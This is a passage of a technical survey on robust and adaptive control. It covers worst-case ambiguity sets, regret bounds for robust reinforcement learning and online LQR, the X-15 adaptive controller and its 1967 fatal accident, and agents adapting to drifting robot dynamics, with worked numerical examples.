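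The assumption makes the plan more pessimistic. On an icy grid, a steady wind from the west would hinder moves to the west and help moves to the east. A rectangular set that allows for this wind also allows for one that always blows against the player, whichever way the player moves. As with nested CVaR, the pessimism accumulates over time. If a reward of 10 requires three successes in a row, each with probability 0.8, its expected value is 5.1. If the probability of success can be 0.1 lower at every step, the worst-case value is 3.4, a loss of about a third, compared with an eighth if only one success were required.

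### Estimation error and deployment shift

An ambiguity set around the estimated probabilities can guard against estimation error. After ten fast runs, the operator has only a rough estimate. As more data arrive, the estimate improves and the set can shrink.

A set can also guard against deployment shift, a difference between the training environment and the one where the policy will be used. More training data do not reduce this difference or show how large it is. If the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, the set stops protecting against deployment shift, just as a posterior does when it narrows. The robust planner's set in the warehouse comparison shrank over time, so it guarded only against estimation error.

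In the workshop machine example, suppose that some probability may shift from "good" to "broken" after a fast run, while the rest of the original table stays fixed. Running slowly is still worth 400.

| Probability nature may move | Worst-case value of running fast | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 574 | Fast |
| 0.05 | 486 | Fast |
| 0.1 | 404 | Fast |
| 0.2 | 255 | Slow |

The robust choice changes if the probability of a breakdown could rise by slightly more than 0.1 in deployment, to about twice its value in training.

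### Updating the set from a stream of data

Bielecki, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Robust Control Under Model Uncertainty*, use a confidence region as the ambiguity set to account for estimation error. A 95 per cent confidence region comes from a procedure that captures the true parameter 95 per cent of the time. Their controller updates the region recursively, using only the previous estimate and the latest observation.

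Suppose an operator can see the records of an identical machine that always runs fast. One breakdown in ten runs gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.40 for the chance of a breakdown. If the chance of wear is known to be 0.3, an operator who plans for the upper end of this interval runs their own machine slowly. Ten breakdowns in a hundred runs narrow the interval to about 0.06 to 0.17, and the operator switches to running fast.

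This operator plans as if the current interval would never change. Bielecki and colleagues go further by adding the estimate to the state, much as the Bayes-adaptive problem adds the posterior. Writing x for the physical state, c for the estimate and Θₜ(c) for the confidence region, they solve

Wₜ(x, c) = minₐ max_{θ ∈ Θₜ(c)} E_θ[ Wₜ₊₁(x′, c′) ],

where W is the worst-case expected cost, x′ the next state and c′ the updated estimate. The plan therefore takes into account that the region will move and shrink. Nature may pick a different parameter from the region at each step, and this choice also determines the data that the planner expects to see. The method assumes that the controller can observe the random disturbances and that its actions do not affect their distribution, so it has no need to explore. In the authors' application, an investor divides money between a risky asset and a bank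 account.

*Fast Online Distributionally Robust Optimization via Data Compression* (Wang and Stellato, 2026) also shrinks the set as data arrive, but for a decision the planner makes afresh each time. The set contains all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the recorded data. If that distance shrinks slowly enough, the decision's true expected cost is, with high probability, no higher than the worst-case cost the planner calculated.

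How slowly the radius must shrink depends on the number of uncertain quantities. For the simplest version of the Wasserstein distance, ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the radius takes four times the data with one or two uncertain quantities and about a thousand times the data with ten. Each observation also adds a constraint, which makes the problem harder to solve.

Wang and Stellato keep the problem small by grouping similar observations into a fixed number of clusters and replacing each cluster with its mean, but this can hide costs. Suppose a shop stocks 5 units and demand is 4 one day and 6 the next. It has one unit left over the first day and is one short the second. With costs of 2 and 3, as in the warehouse, the average is 2.5 a day. Replacing both demands with their mean, 5, gives a calculated cost of zero.

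In the regret bound, the average loss approaches a gap that depends on how far the clustered data differ from the true distribution. More clusters therefore give better decisions, but they take longer to compute. In tests on investment portfolios and a classification problem, clustering cut total computing time by more than a factor of ten with little loss in quality. The method assumes that observations come independently from one fixed distribution, so it offers no lasting protection when deployment differs from training.

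### States that are rare in training but common in deployment

The radius protects against deployment shift only if it stays above zero no matter how much data arrives. Learning then becomes harder, because the agent collects data in the training environment but must perform well in the worst environment in the set. ORVIT's measure of performance is robust regret, which compares the worst-case value of the agent's policy in each episode with the highest worst-case value any policy can achieve.

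The main difficulty is that a robust agent may often reach states after deployment that it rarely reached in training, with almost no data on what to do there. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the information deficit in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*. Rarely reached states matter less to an ordinary agent because they hardly affect its reward.

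For example, an agent enters a corridor. At each of 20 steps, a fair coin decides whether it goes further in or leaves for a room where it collects a reward of 1 at every remaining step. At the end of the corridor are two doors, one of which leads to a reward of 0.5. In training, the agent reaches the doors about once in a million episodes. But a χ² radius of 1 is just large enough to include a coin that always sends the agent further in. This coin is the worst case because the room gives more reward than either door, so an agent evaluated on its worst case always reaches the doors. Until it has tried one of them in training, it can only guess which to choose, and it loses an average of 0.25 in reward per episode.

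He and colleagues measure the difficulty with the supremal visitation ratio. For each policy, step and state, they divide the probability of visiting the state in the worst case by the probability of visiting it in training, and take the largest result. In the corridor, this ratio is about a million. Their algorithm, ORBIT, has regret over K episodes that grows in proportion to the square root of the product of the ratio and K, once K is large. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in general. Regret can therefore be ten times as high when the ratio is 100 as when it is 1.

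Earlier algorithms avoided the difficulty by assuming that the environment has fail states, which give no reward and can never be left. Under total variation, the most damaging change to the environment is to send the agent to a fail state. Every other state is then rarer in the worst case than in training, and the agent's actions make no difference in the fail states. He et al. show that this argument does not hold for χ² and Kullback–Leibler sets.

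### What ORVIT does and what its authors prove

At the start of each episode, ORVIT estimates the training probabilities from counts. It then works backwards from the last step, solving the robust Bellman equation around these estimates. At each step it adds an exploration bonus, which is larger for less familiar actions. The agent therefore plans for the worst case in deployment while still favoring actions it has rarely tried. If an action has a worst-case value of 7 and a bonus of 2, the agent treats it as worth 9 and prefers it to a familiar action worth 8.

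Ghosh and colleagues state that, for χ² sets with radius σ, robust regret for S states and A actions is at most of order √(H⁴(1 + σ)SAK), up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not include the visitation ratio, and they say they need no assumption about it.

This bound fails when the corridor is long enough, because each extra coin toss doubles the number of episodes the agent needs to reach the doors, while the number implied by the bound grows only as a power of the corridor's length. The error is in a step of the proof that adds up a series of differences as if they averaged zero. Their average can be positive, so the sum can grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

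The regret bound for Kullback–Leibler sets contains an exponential factor. With ten steps per episode, this factor alone is about 10⁴³, so the bound is not useful as an estimate of the regret.

The researchers tested ORVIT on a betting game and on a version of Frozen Lake in which falling into a hole ends the episode, averaging over ten runs. ORVIT had lower robust regret than a standard non-robust algorithm, by a margin that grew with episode length, and it needed fewer episodes than ORBIT to reach a given accuracy. But the non-robust algorithm was not designed to minimise robust regret, and neither test resembles the corridor. A gambler who has lost everything and a player who has fallen into a hole have no decisions left to make, so much of what nature can do in these tests leads to states where the agent has nothing to learn.

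He and colleagues also tested ORBIT in environments perturbed by varying amounts from the training environment. In a small simulated problem, the non-robust policy's reward fell sharply as the perturbation grew, and all the robust policies outperformed it once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. On Frozen Lake, the robust policies did better in most but not all cases.

### Neural networks and tree search

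ORVIT and ORBIT store a table with a separate estimate for every state and action, which is impossible when the state is continuous. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) replaces the table with a class of functions, such as neural networks. A second function approximates the worst case, so the agent doesn't have to solve a separate minimisation for every state and action.

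Their regret bound depends on how many different situations the agent must see to reveal every error its value function could make, rather than on the number of states. They assume that applying the robust Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. They also assume that the worst-case environment can't produce outcomes that are impossible in training, which for total variation means assuming that fail states exist.

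Fail states solve the problem of rare states for total variation, but the corridor is a counterexample to the bound for χ². The proof adds up errors along training episodes, whereas robust regret depends on errors along worst-case episodes. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), which extends the problem to several agents, introduces a coefficient for how well training data control errors under the worst-case dynamics. Such a coefficient would have to be very large in an environment like the corridor.

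The experiments used CartPole, where the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps. The researchers trained the total-variation version in the normal environment, then changed the pole's length, weakened the pushes or replaced some actions with random ones. With poles from a quarter to twice the normal length, the robust agent still scored close to 500, while the best non-robust agent scored between about 330 and 480. With pushes 40 to 80 per cent weaker, the robust agent scored about 150 to 400, while a standard deep Q-network, which is not robust, stayed below about 260.

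These results show that robust training can help after changes the agent never saw, but they probably overstate the benefit. The researchers trained each agent only three times, and for each type of change they reported the best of several settings of the robust algorithm. The agent also explored with random actions instead of the theory's optimistic method, so the tests provide little evidence about the regret bound. CartPole also has a fail state, because the reward stops when the pole falls.

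Hafsi and colleagues improve a policy in small steps by following the gradient of its value. In a robust problem, changing the policy can also change which model is worst, which makes the gradient hard to calculate. They derive a formula for the gradient that avoids differentiating the worst-case model with respect to the policy, and on small problems their policies come close to the exact robust ones.

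*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) applies worst-case planning to Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses an action by simulating many possible futures from the current state. The method allows for errors in both the rewards and the transition probabilities. It values a state by taking a power mean of the action values, weighted by how often the search has tried each action. For two equally tried actions worth 4 and 8, an ordinary mean gives 6, while a power mean with exponent 2 gives √((16 + 64)/2), or about 6.3. A higher exponent puts more weight on the better action.

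They prove that the error in the estimated value of the current state shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of simulations, the same rate as for ordinary tree search. In the betting game and on Frozen Lake, the method also performed better than ordinary tree search when the real environment differed from the simulator. Because the agent explores in a simulator, a bad action during the search wastes only computing time. However, the simulator is the nominal model, so someone must build it and decide how wrong it might be.

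### Is worst-case planning too conservative?

Bielecki and colleagues quote an earlier warning that if the true model is close to the best one in the set, the robust solution "could be very bad". In the workshop example, an operator who plans for the worst shift of 0.2 of the probability runs the machine slowly. This policy earns 145 more than running fast if the second workshop is dusty, but 174 less if nothing has changed.

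A Bayesian agent can plan for changes it has never seen by including them in its prior. The usual objection, that a posterior gives no protection from such changes, applies to the earlier examples, including the Bayesian risk MDP, because they assume that the dynamics stay the same after training. Suppose the operator believes that the second workshop is dusty with probability q and cannot change the policy after the move. Running slowly is then better on average only if q is above about 0.55. With q = 0.1, it would earn about 140 less on average than running fast.

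The operator cannot learn q or the radius of the ambiguity set from the 10,000 runs, because all of them took place in the first workshop. Records from other workshops would help with both, but without them the operator has to rely on judgement. Bielecki and colleagues point out that the two approaches are closely related: the lowest worst-case cost a planner can achieve equals the cost a Bayesian planner would expect under the least favourable prior. With any other prior, the Bayesian planner expects a cost no higher than this. That alone does not make the Bayesian policy better in practice, because the expected cost is only as reliable as the prior.

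Robust planning therefore makes most sense when the operator knows roughly how far conditions could change but not how likely they are to change, or when a bad outcome would do more harm than the average reflects. Larger sets did better in the CartPole experiments, where a radius of 0.6 gave 30 to 160 per cent more reward than a radius of 0.2. But the researchers compared the two only in altered environments, which show the benefits of caution but few of its drawbacks.

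The protection also covers only the changes that the set allows. In the first workshop, a slow run never damages the machine, so every model in a χ² set of any radius gives slow runs zero probability of damage. If dust can break the machine even when it runs slowly, a robust planner using such a set is as unprepared as the Bayesian agent.

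## Controlling an unknown linear system without losing stability

None of the agents so far could make their environment unstable. The workshop operator can always repair the machine, and the player on the ice eventually gets out of the hole. But a controller with a wrong model of an aircraft can push it further off course with every correction, and the aircraft may break up before the controller has enough data to improve the model.

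The simplest example has one state and one input:

x′ = ax + bu + w.

Here x might be the tilt of a rocket, u the correction, x′ the tilt one step later and w random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Let a = 1.5 and b = 1. Without correction, the tilt grows by half at every step. The input u = −1.5x cancels the tilt, leaving only the noise. An agent that estimates b at 0.5 expects each unit of input to have half its true effect, so it doubles the correction to u = −3x. Ignoring noise, the next state is 1.5x − 3x = −1.5x. A tilt of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and reaches about 58 after ten steps.

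Under any rule u = kx, each step multiplies the state by a + bk. The rule stabilises the system if this factor is between −1 and 1, which here means k is between −2.5 and −0.5. With several states and inputs, a, b and k become matrices A, B and K, and every eigenvalue of A + BK must have an absolute value below 1.

Whether an error in the model destabilises the system also depends on what the agent is minimising. In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard benchmark, the cost of each step is quadratic in the state and the input, for example x² + u². The Bellman equation then reduces to the Riccati equation, which for one state is

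P = 1 + a²P/(1 + b²P), with the best rule k = −abP/(1 + b²P).

In the example, P is about 2.63, which is also the lowest possible average cost per step, and the best rule is u = −1.09x. The penalty on large inputs now limits an agent that wrongly estimates b at 0.5 to u = −1.87x. The system stays stable, at an average cost of 5.2. It would become unstable only if the agent's estimate of b fell below about 0.36 or rose above about 2.7.

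### Recursive least squares

The agent can estimate a and b by regularised least squares, the method in *The Confusing Instance Principle for Online Linear Quadratic Control* (2025). It picks the values that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors plus a penalty for moving away from an initial guess. Recursive least squares gives the same answer one step at a time, so the agent does not have to store past data. Write z for the pair (x, u), â and b̂ for the estimates, and M for a matrix that describes their uncertainty. After each transition the agent computes

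- the prediction error e = x′ − âx − b̂u,
- the gain L = Mz/(1 + zᵀMz),
- the new estimates (â, b̂) + eL, and
- the new matrix M − LzᵀM.

If the noise and the prior are both normal, the estimates are the posterior means and M is the posterior covariance matrix, so these updates compute the new posterior, just as adding one to a Dirichlet count does.

Suppose the agent starts with estimates of 1.5 and 0.5, each with variance 1, and tries to cancel the state in one step. At x = 1 it applies u = −3 and predicts a next state of 0. If the noise is zero, it observes −1.5. The gain is (1/11, −3/11), and the estimates move to about 1.36 and 0.91. Both are wrong, but their ratio is 1.5, so the agent's next rule is u = −1.5x, which is exactly right. This is partly luck, since a different prior would have given a different ratio.

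### Why the agent must disturb its own system

As long as the agent follows a fixed rule u = kx, it can learn only the sum a + bk from its data. The noise does not help, because when it changes the state, the input changes in proportion.

An LQR agent can get stuck as a result. Suppose its estimates are a = 0.98 and b = 0.36. Under this model the system would settle by itself, so the agent corrects gently, with u = −0.8x, and expects the next state to be 0.7x on average. The true system gives 1.5x − 0.8x, which is also 0.7x. Because the predictions are right, the estimates don't change, and the agent's LQR cost stays 22 per cent higher than necessary for as long as it runs. The workshop operator who never ran the machine fast was in the same position. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) cites a 1986 result by Polderman that controllers of this kind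 generally converge to the optimal rule only if they identify the true parameters.

The usual remedy is excitation, in which the agent adds a small random number to each input so that the input no longer depends only on the state. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows how much to add. If the noise has variance σ², the squared error of the estimates after T steps is about 1/(Tσ²), ignoring constants. The extra cost per step is proportional to this error, because the cost is nearly flat around the best rule, as it was around the best stock level in the warehouse. Over T steps, the wrong estimates therefore add about 1/σ² to the total cost, while the noise itself adds about Tσ².

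For 10,000 steps, the total is smallest at σ² = 0.01, where each part is 100. Making the variance ten times larger or smaller raises the total from 200 to 1,010. The best variance is proportional to 1/√T, which makes regret proportional to √T. An agent that does not know how long it will run can reduce the variance as it goes.

### Stages that double in length

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) combines these parts into one algorithm. The agent follows the certainty-equivalent rule with added noise for a stage, re-estimates the system, solves the Riccati equation again and starts the next stage, which is twice as long. It computes only about 20 policies in a million steps, each based on roughly twice as much data as the one before.

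Frequent policy changes can themselves make a system unstable. For example, suppose one policy updates a system's two quantities, p and q, to 0.5p + 2q and 0.5q, while another updates them to 0.5p and 2p + 0.5q. Either policy alone brings both quantities to zero, but alternating between them multiplies the state by about 4.5 every two steps.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Etesami, 2026) studies systems that have to switch between several modes with unknown dynamics. The learner finds out which mode comes next only when it switches, and it has to stay in each mode long enough to meet a requirement on the size of the state. Expected regret grows with the number of switches raised to the power 3/4, plus the number of switches that tend to make later ones more costly.

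### The square-root rate

Regret here is the total cost over T steps minus T times the lowest possible average cost. *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári, 2011) derived the first regret bound for this problem, which grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. The agent keeps a confidence set around its least-squares estimate and acts as if the most favourable system in the set were the true one, without adding noise to its actions.

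Optimism of this kind frees the stuck agent. Every model with a − 0.8b = 0.7 fits its data equally well. If the agent knows that b lies between 0.3 and 2, the most favourable of these models has a = 2.3 and b = 2, with an average cost of 2.19. The best rule for that model is u = −1.03x, which the agent expects to shrink the state from x to 0.24x. The state actually shrinks only to 0.47x, so the data soon rule the model out.

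Simchowitz and Foster describe the method as computationally inefficient, with a regret bound that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2018) presented the first algorithm proven to run in polynomial time and, with high probability, to have regret that grows more slowly than T. The algorithm adds noise and chooses a controller that works for every system within the estimation error, an ambiguity set that shrinks as data accumulates. Its regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T. The 2019 analysis above closed this gap by showing that the performance lost to a wrong model depends on the square of the error.

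Simchowitz and Foster prove that for almost any system and any algorithm, there is a nearby system on which regret grows at least as fast as √T. This rules out the logarithmic growth that many researchers had hoped for because simpler learning problems with costs of this shape allow it. The argument uses systems that behave identically under the true system's best rule. For example, a system with a = 1.61 and b = 1.1 responds to u = −1.087x exactly as the true system does, but its own best rule is u = −1.112x. An agent that does well on both systems has to tell them apart, which requires departing from the best rule and so adds to its regret.

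Their simple algorithm achieves this rate, with the best possible dependence on the number of states and inputs. For a system with 100 states and one input, the bound is about 100 times smaller than the 2019 bound. The constants are less informative. The extra cost of a slightly wrong model is at most 142P⁸ times the squared error, but in the one-state example this factor is about 325,000, while the true factor is about 7.5.

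### Who supplies the first controller

These results differ in what the agent has at the start. Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári's agent receives no controller, but it must know a bounded set of systems that contains the true one. The algorithms of Dean and colleagues and of Simchowitz and Foster start with a controller that already stabilises the true system. Such a controller is substantial prior knowledge, although Simchowitz and Foster write that their analysis removes the need for prior knowledge of the system. If b could be either 1 or −1, for instance, no single k would stabilise both systems, so a working controller at least reveals the direction in which the input acts.

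Starting from a tilt of 1 with no control, the total cost reaches about 2,700 after ten steps even without noise, as much as the best rule accumulates in 1,000 steps. After twenty steps it reaches 8.8 million, as much as the best rule accumulates in 3.4 million steps. An agent that begins without a stabilising controller can therefore lose more in the first few seconds than the √T bound allows for the rest of the run.

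Recent work makes progress on other parts of the problem but still requires this condition. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) implements optimism with little computation by having the agent solve an ordinary LQR problem with a modified cost, much as Ma and Lee's agent adds a measure of uncertainty to its reward. The analysis starts from a good initial guess, and the paper suggests a warm-up phase to obtain a rough model and a stabilising controller.

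*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* shows an exception to the √T rate when some inputs, or combinations of inputs, are not penalized. Certainty equivalence can then keep expected regret to a power of log T, even if the data never identify all the parameters. The one-state example shows why this is plausible. If only x² is penalized, the best rule is u = −(a/b)x. All models with the same ratio a/b have the same best rule, so the agent does not need to know which one is true.

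### An adaptive controller in flight

Engineers flew adaptive controllers half a century before these theorems. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew above Mach 6 and higher than 100 km. The third of the three built carried the MH-96, a controller that adjusted its own gain. The gain is how far the controller moves the control surfaces for a given error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. The right gain changes greatly during a flight, because the surfaces have almost no effect in thin air and their effect grows within seconds during re-entry. This effect is b in the linear equation, so as b rises from near zero, the gain has to fall.

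The MH-96 measured b indirectly instead of estimating it explicitly. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that it raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability. A filter picked out oscillations near the loop's natural frequency, and the controller raised the gain when they were smaller than a fixed threshold and lowered it when they were larger. In the one-state example, the system under the rule u = −gx begins to oscillate without dying out when g reaches 2.5/b, so the gain at that point reveals b. The MH-96's small, constant oscillation also served as excitation, since without it the controller would have had nothing to measure.

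The method worked well for most of the programme. Over 65 flights, only two persistent faults affected performance. Pilots rated the aircraft about as highly as the two with fixed gains, and considered it better outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. In a simulator, the controller kept the aircraft flyable even after engineers altered its aerodynamics so much that nobody could have flown it unaided.

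The controller set its gain from a single signal, and *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (Thompson and Welsh, 1970) describes how this could leave the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contain oscillations at the frequency the filter let through, and these made the controller lower the gain too far. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, and the controller then raised the gain too far. The control surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second, and once the loop commanded a higher rate, the oscillation sustained itself.

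### The loss of the third X-15

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams launched on a flight planned to reach an altitude of 76 km. A minute later, at about 27 km, the motor of an experiment in the right wing pod began arcing, which disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct what followed second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

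The noise repeatedly drove the gain down. This would hardly have mattered at low altitude, because even the lowest gain was good enough to fly with. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control when to switch on the small rockets that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for its control surfaces. Because the gain was low, the rockets stayed off for most of the time above the atmosphere, and no light or dial showed Adams that they were off. During a planned manoeuvre the aircraft rolled further than intended, and its nose began to drift to the right. The aircraft peaked at 81 km, according to NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*.

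Three minutes after launch, Adams switched to a separate hand control for the rockets. He apparently misread his main instrument and turned the nose further away from the direction of flight, until the aircraft was flying sideways. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) places the loss of control at 70 km and close to Mach 5. During the spin, which lasted about half a minute, Adams's large commands and the rapid rotation hid the oscillation that would normally have lowered the gain, so the gain climbed to its maximum.

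At about 37 km the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. The gain should have been falling as the air grew denser, but within seconds the tail surfaces were swinging back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed. The controller again failed to reduce the gain. Since the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams lost control of both. The aircraft broke up at about 18 km, 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and he was killed. As of 2014, this was the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014).

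### Causes outside the controller

The chain of events began with a commercial motor that nobody had tested for high altitude. It had worked on lower flights, and management did not require tests because the experiment was not critical to the flight. NASA (2015) adds that ground staff did not report the faults they saw because they assumed the pilot knew more than they did. The flight controller kept telling Adams that he was in good shape. The instrument Adams misread had two modes and did not show which was active.

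Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. They also think the final oscillation would probably not have occurred if he had turned off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required. The accident board had speculated that he was prone to a form of spatial disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues find no evidence that it affected him during the climb or the experiments.

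Thompson and Welsh point out that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the last failure, but they insist that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved". The controller was supposed to work despite slow actuators and shared surfaces. It did what its designers intended, but they had not considered this combination of events.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, go much further and claim that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with a modern adaptive controller. Their design has a real improvement: it calculates how much of the error comes from actuators that have reached their limits and adapts only to the rest, so it does not push harder when they saturate. But the claim rests on a simulation in which one tail surface suddenly loses 80 per cent of its effect, whereas in NASA's accounts the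 fault was electrical noise that lowered the gain and kept the steering rockets off. The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive roll or the recovery from the spin, and it could not test what a confused pilot would have done with the new controller.

NASA's later designs give adaptation a smaller role. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall describe an adaptive component for the Space Launch System, a heavy rocket. The component is added to a classical controller whose gains follow a schedule fixed in advance. It raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its course and lowers the gain when it detects unwanted oscillations. In 2013, engineers tested the component on a fighter aircraft over more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

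### What a stability test can find

For a linear system, average cost reveals instability if the run is long enough, because the long-run average cost of an unstable rule is infinite. *A Spectral Filtering Approach to Regret Analysis of Distributed Online Control* (2026) points to results that connect regret bounds with stability even when an adversary chooses the disturbances. The connection is not complete, however, because *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) shows that low regret is possible for a system that the usual stabilisation assumption would exclude. This could happen if part of the state grows whatever the agent does, since the best policy also incurs the cost of that growth, which therefore cancels out of the regret. As in the workshop, a stable policy can also be a poor one. In the one-state example, the rule u = −2.4x has 13 times the cost of the best rule.

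Real systems also have limits that ordinary operation may never reach. Suppose the input in the example cannot exceed 10 in either direction. Under the best rule, the tilt usually stays within 2 or 3 and would almost certainly not exceed 10 in a million steps. The average cost would be 2.63, the same as without a limit. But from a tilt of 21, even the full correction leaves a tilt of 1.5 × 21 − 10 = 21.5, then 22.25 at the next step, and the rocket never recovers. The average cost does not reveal this boundary, but a test that starts the system at increasingly large tilts would find it at 20.

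The X-15's record of 65 flights was an average of this kind. The oscillation that destroyed the aircraft needed a high gain and saturated actuators at the same time. Good pilot ratings on ordinary flights could not rule out that combination. Engineers in the 1960s could already look for such cases with describing function analysis, which calculates the size and frequency at which an oscillation can sustain itself in a system with limits. The later review used this method to explain the X-15's behaviour. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, told NASA that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed the problem.

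## Robots whose dynamics change without warning

The X-15's controller had to keep changing its gain because the air around the aircraft changed during every flight. Most of the learners in earlier sections assume that the true dynamics stay fixed. But a robot's dynamics change when it picks up a heavy load, wears out a motor or steps from carpet onto a wet floor, often without any signal that they have changed. A change in the true dynamics over time is called drift.

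### Why experience slows adaptation

Suppose dust gets into the machine after the workshop operator has made 1,000 fast runs. The chance of a breakdown rises from 0.1 to 0.3, as in the dusty workshop of the worst-case example, and running slowly becomes the better choice. An agent using certainty equivalence switches to running slowly once its estimate of this chance passes about 0.2. But its posterior gives the old runs the same weight as the new ones, so if outcomes occur in their expected proportions, the agent needs about 1,050 more fast runs before it switches. Including the days spent on service and repairs, this takes nearly 1,700 days, and the agent loses about 2,500 in reward. After 10,000 old runs, it would need about 10,500 new ones.

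One remedy is to forget old observations gradually. The agent multiplies all its counts by a factor such as 0.99 before it adds each new observation, so an observation counts only 0.37 times as much after 100 more have arrived. Another remedy is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent observations.

| Data behind the estimate | Fast runs until the agent switches | Standard deviation of the estimate before the change |
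|---|---|---|
| All data, 1,000 old runs | 1,050 | 0.009 |
| All data, 10,000 old runs | 10,500 | 0.003 |
| Last 100 runs | 52 | 0.03 |
| Forgetting factor 0.99 | 72 | 0.02 |
| Forgetting factor 0.9 | 7 | 0.07 |

The last column shows the drawback of forgetting. An agent that forgets never settles on a precise estimate, however long the machine stays the same. With a factor of 0.9, two breakdowns in a row are enough to make it stop running the machine fast, even though the machine hasn't changed.

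With change detection, the agent keeps all its data until recent results suggest that the dynamics have changed. For example, the operator could keep a running total that rises by 0.8 after each breakdown, falls by 0.2 after each fast run without one, and never drops below zero. While the chance of a breakdown is 0.1, the total tends to fall back towards zero. If the chance rises to 0.3, the total climbs by 0.1 per run on average, so an alarm set at 5 goes off about 50 runs after the change, and the agent can then discard its old counts. A lower alarm level detects the change sooner but causes more false alarms.

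None of these methods helps if conditions improve while the agent is running the machine slowly, because it cannot notice that the dust has gone. Forgetting and restarting also throw away knowledge that the agent may need again. A delivery robot that alternates between full and empty would have to relearn its dynamics after every switch.

### Sorting observations into old and new models

*Task-Agnostic Online Reinforcement Learning with an Infinite Mixture of Gaussian Processes* (2020) presents an agent that keeps a separate model for each kind of dynamics it has encountered. Nobody tells the agent how many kinds there are or when the dynamics change. The mixture is "infinite" because the agent can always add another model.

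Each model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome of a new situation from the outcomes of similar ones and gives the uncertainty of the prediction. Here it predicts the change in state from the current state and action. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the data contain a single transition, in which the state changed by 1. For the same state and action, the model predicts a change of 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.30. One length scale away (the distance over which outcomes stay similar), it predicts 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.82. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior.

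After every step, the agent decides which model the latest observation belongs to. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability density that the model assigned to the observation, and picks the model with the largest product. A model's prior weight grows with the number of times the agent has moved to it from the model in use one step earlier. That earlier model also gets a "sticky" bonus, which favours staying with it. A model that does not exist yet gets a small fixed prior weight.

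Suppose the agent is using model A. So far it has stayed with A 98 times and switched from A to model B once. The sticky bonus is 1 and the weight for a new model is 0.1. The latest observation has a density of 0.001 under A, 0.5 under B and 0.02 under a new model.

| Model | Prior weight | Density | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

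The agent switches to B. If the density under A had been 0.01, the product for A would have been 0.99 and the agent would have stayed with A. The sticky bonus and the transition counts prevent a single odd observation from causing a switch, but they delay the response to a real change. The researchers suspect that this explains the short delays in their tests. When they replaced this prior with the standard one, which ignores the order of the observations, the agent assigned data to the wrong models and earned lower, more variable rewards.

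### Updating the models and planning with them

The agent adds the new observation to the chosen model and adjusts that model's parameters. It leaves the other models unchanged, so their earlier knowledge is still available when the agent needs it. Prediction with a Gaussian process gets slower as its data accumulate, so the agent trims each model's data when they reach a fixed size. In two of the three test environments, it cuts 1,500 observations to the 1,300 that best preserve the model's predictions.

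The agent assigns each observation to a model only once, so early mistakes can leave it with unnecessary models. Once a new model has collected 5 to 15 observations, depending on the environment, the agent compares the new model's predictions with those of the older models and merges it with the closest one if they are similar enough. The agent also absorbs a new model into another if it has not collected that many observations when the next one appears.

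The agent plans afresh at every step, so no stored policy needs changing. It draws 200 random sequences of 20 actions, simulates them with the chosen model, and keeps the 20 or so with the highest reward. It then draws 200 more sequences that resemble these, and after five rounds it takes the first action of the best one. Replanning limits the damage from a wrong prediction, because each new plan starts from the state the agent has actually reached. But each decision takes about 20,000 simulated steps, which a real robot would have to finish before its next action was due. In the simulated pole task below, actions are 0.04 seconds apart.

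### Tests in simulation

The researchers tested the agent in three simulated environments. In the first, a cart has to swing a pole upright while the pole's length and mass cycle through four combinations. In the second, a two-legged robot has to run as fast as it can while its torso switches between two weights. In the third, a car has to turn left at a junction where another car behaves in one of three ways. The conditions change every three episodes without notice.

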